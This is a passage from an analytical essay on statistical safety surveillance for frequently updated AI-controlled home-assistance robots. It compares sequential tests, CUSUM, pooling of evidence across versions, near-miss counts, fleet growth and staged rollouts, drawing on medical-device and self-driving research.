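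The next table shows Kulldorff and Silva's exact results converted into days for 2,000 robots. The figures apply if one version stays in use until the expected number of reports reaches 10, and if no alarm can sound before the third report.

| True rate | Chance of an alarm | Average time to alarm, all events reported | Average time to alarm, one in ten reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times normal | 73% | 20 days | 200 days |
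| 3 times normal | 99% | 12 days | 120 days |
| 4 times normal | Almost 100% | 7 days | 65 days |
| 10 times normal | Almost 100% | 2 days | 16 days |

With full reporting, a very dangerous version would be obvious within days. A version that doubled the failure rate would take about three weeks to detect on average, and by then it would have been replaced.

Sequential tests can work well on a product that stays the same. *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing* (Kelly, Stanford and colleagues, 2026) applied MaxSPRT and two other methods to Australian reports about pelvic mesh. All three detected an excess of pain in the second half of 2014, about three years before regulators withdrew the mesh used to treat prolapse. But the study had only 102 reports on pelvic mesh from more than five years, a period in which the robot would have gone through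 over 130 versions.

Another method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, suits a changing product better. It can use the same score as Wald's test but never lets the score fall below zero. Otherwise a long run of good versions would push the score far down, and it would have to climb all the way back before it could reveal a bad version. For the 2,000 robots, each event would add 0.69 and each day would subtract 0.2. With an alarm level of 3, the maker would get a false alarm about every 11 months and would detect a doubling in the event rate after about 30 days on average. The score carries over from one version to the next, so evidence keeps accumulating if the fault persists. If the next update removes the fault, the score will usually fall back without an alarm.

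All these methods depend on stable data. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* notes that sequential tests assume the data used in earlier analyses will not change, but real reports arrive late and companies revise them. The normal rate can also shift for reasons unrelated to safety. In early work on the US vaccine system, an older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its gentler replacement, contrary to what researchers expected from earlier studies. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* attributes this mainly to better data collection, which had raised the recorded seizure rate over time. A robot maker could similarly blame a change to the arm for a rise in recorded falls if the same update also improved fall detection.

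### False alarms from many versions and many harms

The seven-event rule gives a false alarm for 2.4% of normal versions, so the chance of at least one false alarm over a year's 26 versions is 47%. If the maker tracks ten equally rare kinds of harm, it runs 260 tests a year and should expect about six false alarms.

The simplest remedy is to divide one error allowance among all the tests. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, calculate that 100 independent checks, each with a 5% error rate, have a 99.4% chance of at least one error. Dividing a single 5% allowance among the 100 checks reduces that chance to 4.9%. But for the robot, dividing 5% among a year's 26 versions would raise the number of events needed to trigger an alarm from seven to ten, and the chance of detecting a doubled event rate would drop from 33% to 6%.

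Dubey and Huo propose keeping a running total of evidence, which they describe as a gambler's wealth, and not resetting it when the model changes. Before each question to an AI system, the gambler bets that the system will miss the right answer more often than its permitted rate. While the system stays within that rate, the gambler cannot expect to profit, so a large gain is evidence of a problem. In simulations with a language model answering exam questions, the method raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful change. It raised none in the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change.

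The maker would have to find out whether each answer was right, so this approach is much better suited to monitoring a robot's speech recognition than to monitoring broken hips. An alarm also shows only that some version exceeded its limit, and that version may not be the one now running.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the maker does about them. Six a year is a small burden if an engineer spends a day reading logs after each one, but six a year could do more harm than the faults if each one leads the maker to switch off the steadying function in 2,000 homes.

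### Pooling similar versions

A maker can get more data by combining versions. Four consecutive versions provide 112,000 robot-days, which gives an 85% chance of detecting a doubled rate if all four share the fault. If only one has it, the chance is 17%, about half the chance of detecting it by testing that version alone. Pooling therefore helps only if the versions are alike in whether they have the fault, which the maker does not yet know.

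Experts on self-driving cars disagree about how much evidence to keep from earlier software versions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strictest view, that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested. It says reusing evidence across versions is probably infeasible for machine learning, because nobody can explain well enough what has changed.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, allow some reuse and calculate its price. They start with 90% confidence, from engineering evidence, that version A of a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. After 69 million miles without a death, they can be 95% confident that A is at least as safe as the average driver. How far version B must then drive to earn the same confidence depends on how sure they are that B is no worse than A:

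- If they are certain, B needs no further miles.
- If they are 99% sure, B needs about 19 million miles without a death.
- If they are 80% sure, B needs about 170 million, far more than A did.

The last figure looks absurd, but A started with strong engineering evidence of its own, while the calculation assumes only that B is probably no worse than A. A robot maker that makes the same argument after every update needs good grounds each time to be nearly certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, and laboratory tests of a general AI model rarely provide them.

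One compromise between fully reusing old data and discarding it is to give it less weight. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) takes this approach. In its example, 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios before a change count as about 120 after it. However, the change was from winter to summer driving with the same car, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

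For the robot, a discount could work like this, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

estimated rate = (w × old events + new events) ÷ (w × old robot-days + new robot-days)

Suppose the last ten versions had 28 events in 280,000 robot-days and the new one has 6 in 28,000. Without pooling, the new version's estimated rate is 2.1 per 10,000 robot-days. Giving the earlier data a weight of 0.1 lowers the estimate to 1.6, and full pooling lowers it to 1.1, close to the earlier versions' rate of 1.0. The estimate depends largely on the weight, so the maker should set the weight in advance, as it should the rules for grouping versions.

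Pooling data on different companies' robots would be even riskier. Rijhwani (2026), in *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events*, analysed 8,617 MAUDE reports on catheters that remove blood clots. A model with a separate profile for each manufacturer predicted held-out reports better than one that pooled the manufacturers. Some of the difference between manufacturers may come from how they report problems rather than from their catheters, but pooling would hide both kinds of difference.

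### Counting near misses

If each of the 2,000 robots assists with eight stands a day, and there are three slips per 10,000 stands, the robots will have about 67 slips per version. That is enough for the maker to detect a doubling of the slip rate in about two days.

But slips are useful only if they predict injuries. Zhao and colleagues explain how a similar measure for self-driving cars, the number of times a human driver takes over, can mislead. Some drivers take over unnecessarily, and some dangerous moments go unnoticed because nothing happens. As the software improves, drivers may also pay less attention and more often fail to take over when they should. Rewarding a company for a low count encourages it to reduce the count rather than the danger. Even a count that has fallen for years does not prove the latest update is safe, because the trend may not hold after the update.

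The type of near miss also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that logs recording only that a failure happened can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to use them cautiously. If a robot's safety controller makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions, the danger depends largely on whether it stopped the arm needlessly or failed to stop it.

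Software that automatically detects near misses also makes errors. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested monitors that predict when a robot's learned movements are about to fail. In simulation, the new monitor gave false alarms on 8% to 9% of successful attempts, and on 19% to 37% when several changes were combined. At 8%, the 2,000 robots would record about 18,000 false near misses per version, compared with 67 real slips. If an update raised the false alarm rate to 19%, the number of recorded near misses would more than double even if the arm slipped no more often.

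*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalibrating alert thresholds and statistical baselines after a model update. That makes sense for a monitor that no longer works properly. But if the maker also resets the normal slip rate to match the new version, any extra slips the update causes will count as normal. The maker should keep the old slip rate as the baseline and have people check a sample of the recordings.

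### Enlarging the fleet

A fleet of about 7,100 robots would produce 100,000 robot-days in a single two-week version. More robots also mean more people exposed to a bad one:

| Robots in use | Days to reach 100,000 robot-days | Extra events by then, if the rate doubles | Extra events in 14 days | Extra events during a 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50 | 10 | 2.8 | 6 |
| 7,100 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 21 |
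| 20,000 | 5 | 10 | 28 | 60 |

The third column is the same for every fleet because a test needs a certain number of events, however quickly they come. A large fleet does more harm than a small one only because the manufacturer can't stop a bad version as soon as there is enough evidence. A manufacturer has 30 days to report an injury to the FDA, and in that time a fleet of 20,000 would have 60 extra serious events.

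Releasing an update in stages limits this exposure. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a method from Uber in which a new feature might reach 1% of users on the first day, then 5%, 20% and 50%, and everyone on the fifth. A sequential test compares these users with a control group throughout. This works for app crashes because they are common. With 2,000 robots, the first four days would produce only 1,520 robot-days. Even if the update doubled the rate of serious events, there would be a 74% chance of seeing none before it reached every robot. Slower stages would help, but a version that lasts 14 days leaves little time for them.

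*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) calls this kind of problem a "cyclic dependency", because only wide use can resolve the uncertainty about safety, but that uncertainty is a reason not to allow wide use. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, suggest letting a fleet grow only as fast as its record justifies. If engineers are about 90% sure at the start that a system has no dangerous design faults, a year without accidents in a fleet of constant size supports 95% confidence in about five more accident-free years. If the fleet grows steadily from nothing, a year without accidents supports the same confidence for only about another year and a half, because a larger fleet gets through the same amount of operation sooner. Their calculation assumes that the system stays the same, and nobody could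 honestly start with 90% confidence that a general AI model has no dangerous faults.

### Whether fast updates limit the harm

There is a good objection to all this. If a bad version lasts only two weeks, it can't hurt many people, so perhaps it matters less that nobody detects it. For the 2,000 robots, a doubled rate means 0.2 extra serious events a day, and the total depends on how long the fault survives:

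| What happens to the fault | Average duration | Extra serious events |
|---|---|---|
| The next update happens to remove it | 14 days | 2.8 |
| It persists until a CUSUM detects it, with full reporting | About 30 days | 6 |
| It persists until a CUSUM detects it, with one event in ten reported | About 300 days | 59 |
| It persists unnoticed for a year | 365 days | 73 |

The objection holds for faults that the next update removes. Such a fault does less than half the harm of one in a long-lived version that goes unnoticed by the maker for 30 days. But an update removes an unknown fault only by luck. If the maker keeps reusing the training data or prompt that caused the fault, the next version will probably have it too.

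As with bio-creep, the danger is greatest if the maker compares each version only with its predecessor, because it then has just one good chance to notice the fault. With full reporting, the probability of noticing it is at most 33%. If a missed fault lasts a year, the expected harm is about 50 extra events (0.33 × 2.8 + 0.67 × 73). Running a CUSUM continuously against a fixed normal rate would catch the persistent fault in about 30 days, whether the maker updates every fortnight or once a year.

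Frequent updates therefore hinder detection of a lasting problem less than they first appear to, provided that nobody resets the count. They make the cause harder to find, since the fault may have entered two or more versions before the alarm. They also create more chances for new faults. If one update in 20 doubles the event rate, 26 updates a year will introduce 1.3 such faults on average. These cause about 4 extra events a year if each lasts one version, but about 47 if each persists until the end of the year. A single yearly update containing all the same changes would probably not introduce fewer faults than the 26 small ones combined.

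A maker can update different functions at different rates. It could change exercise videos every two weeks but keep each version of the model that controls how the robot steadies people for at least 50 days, which would still allow seven updates a year. That is possible only if the steadying function has its own model. If one general AI model both holds the conversation and controls the arm, every update to improve the conversation also changes the model controlling the arm, and the period for detecting arm failures starts over.
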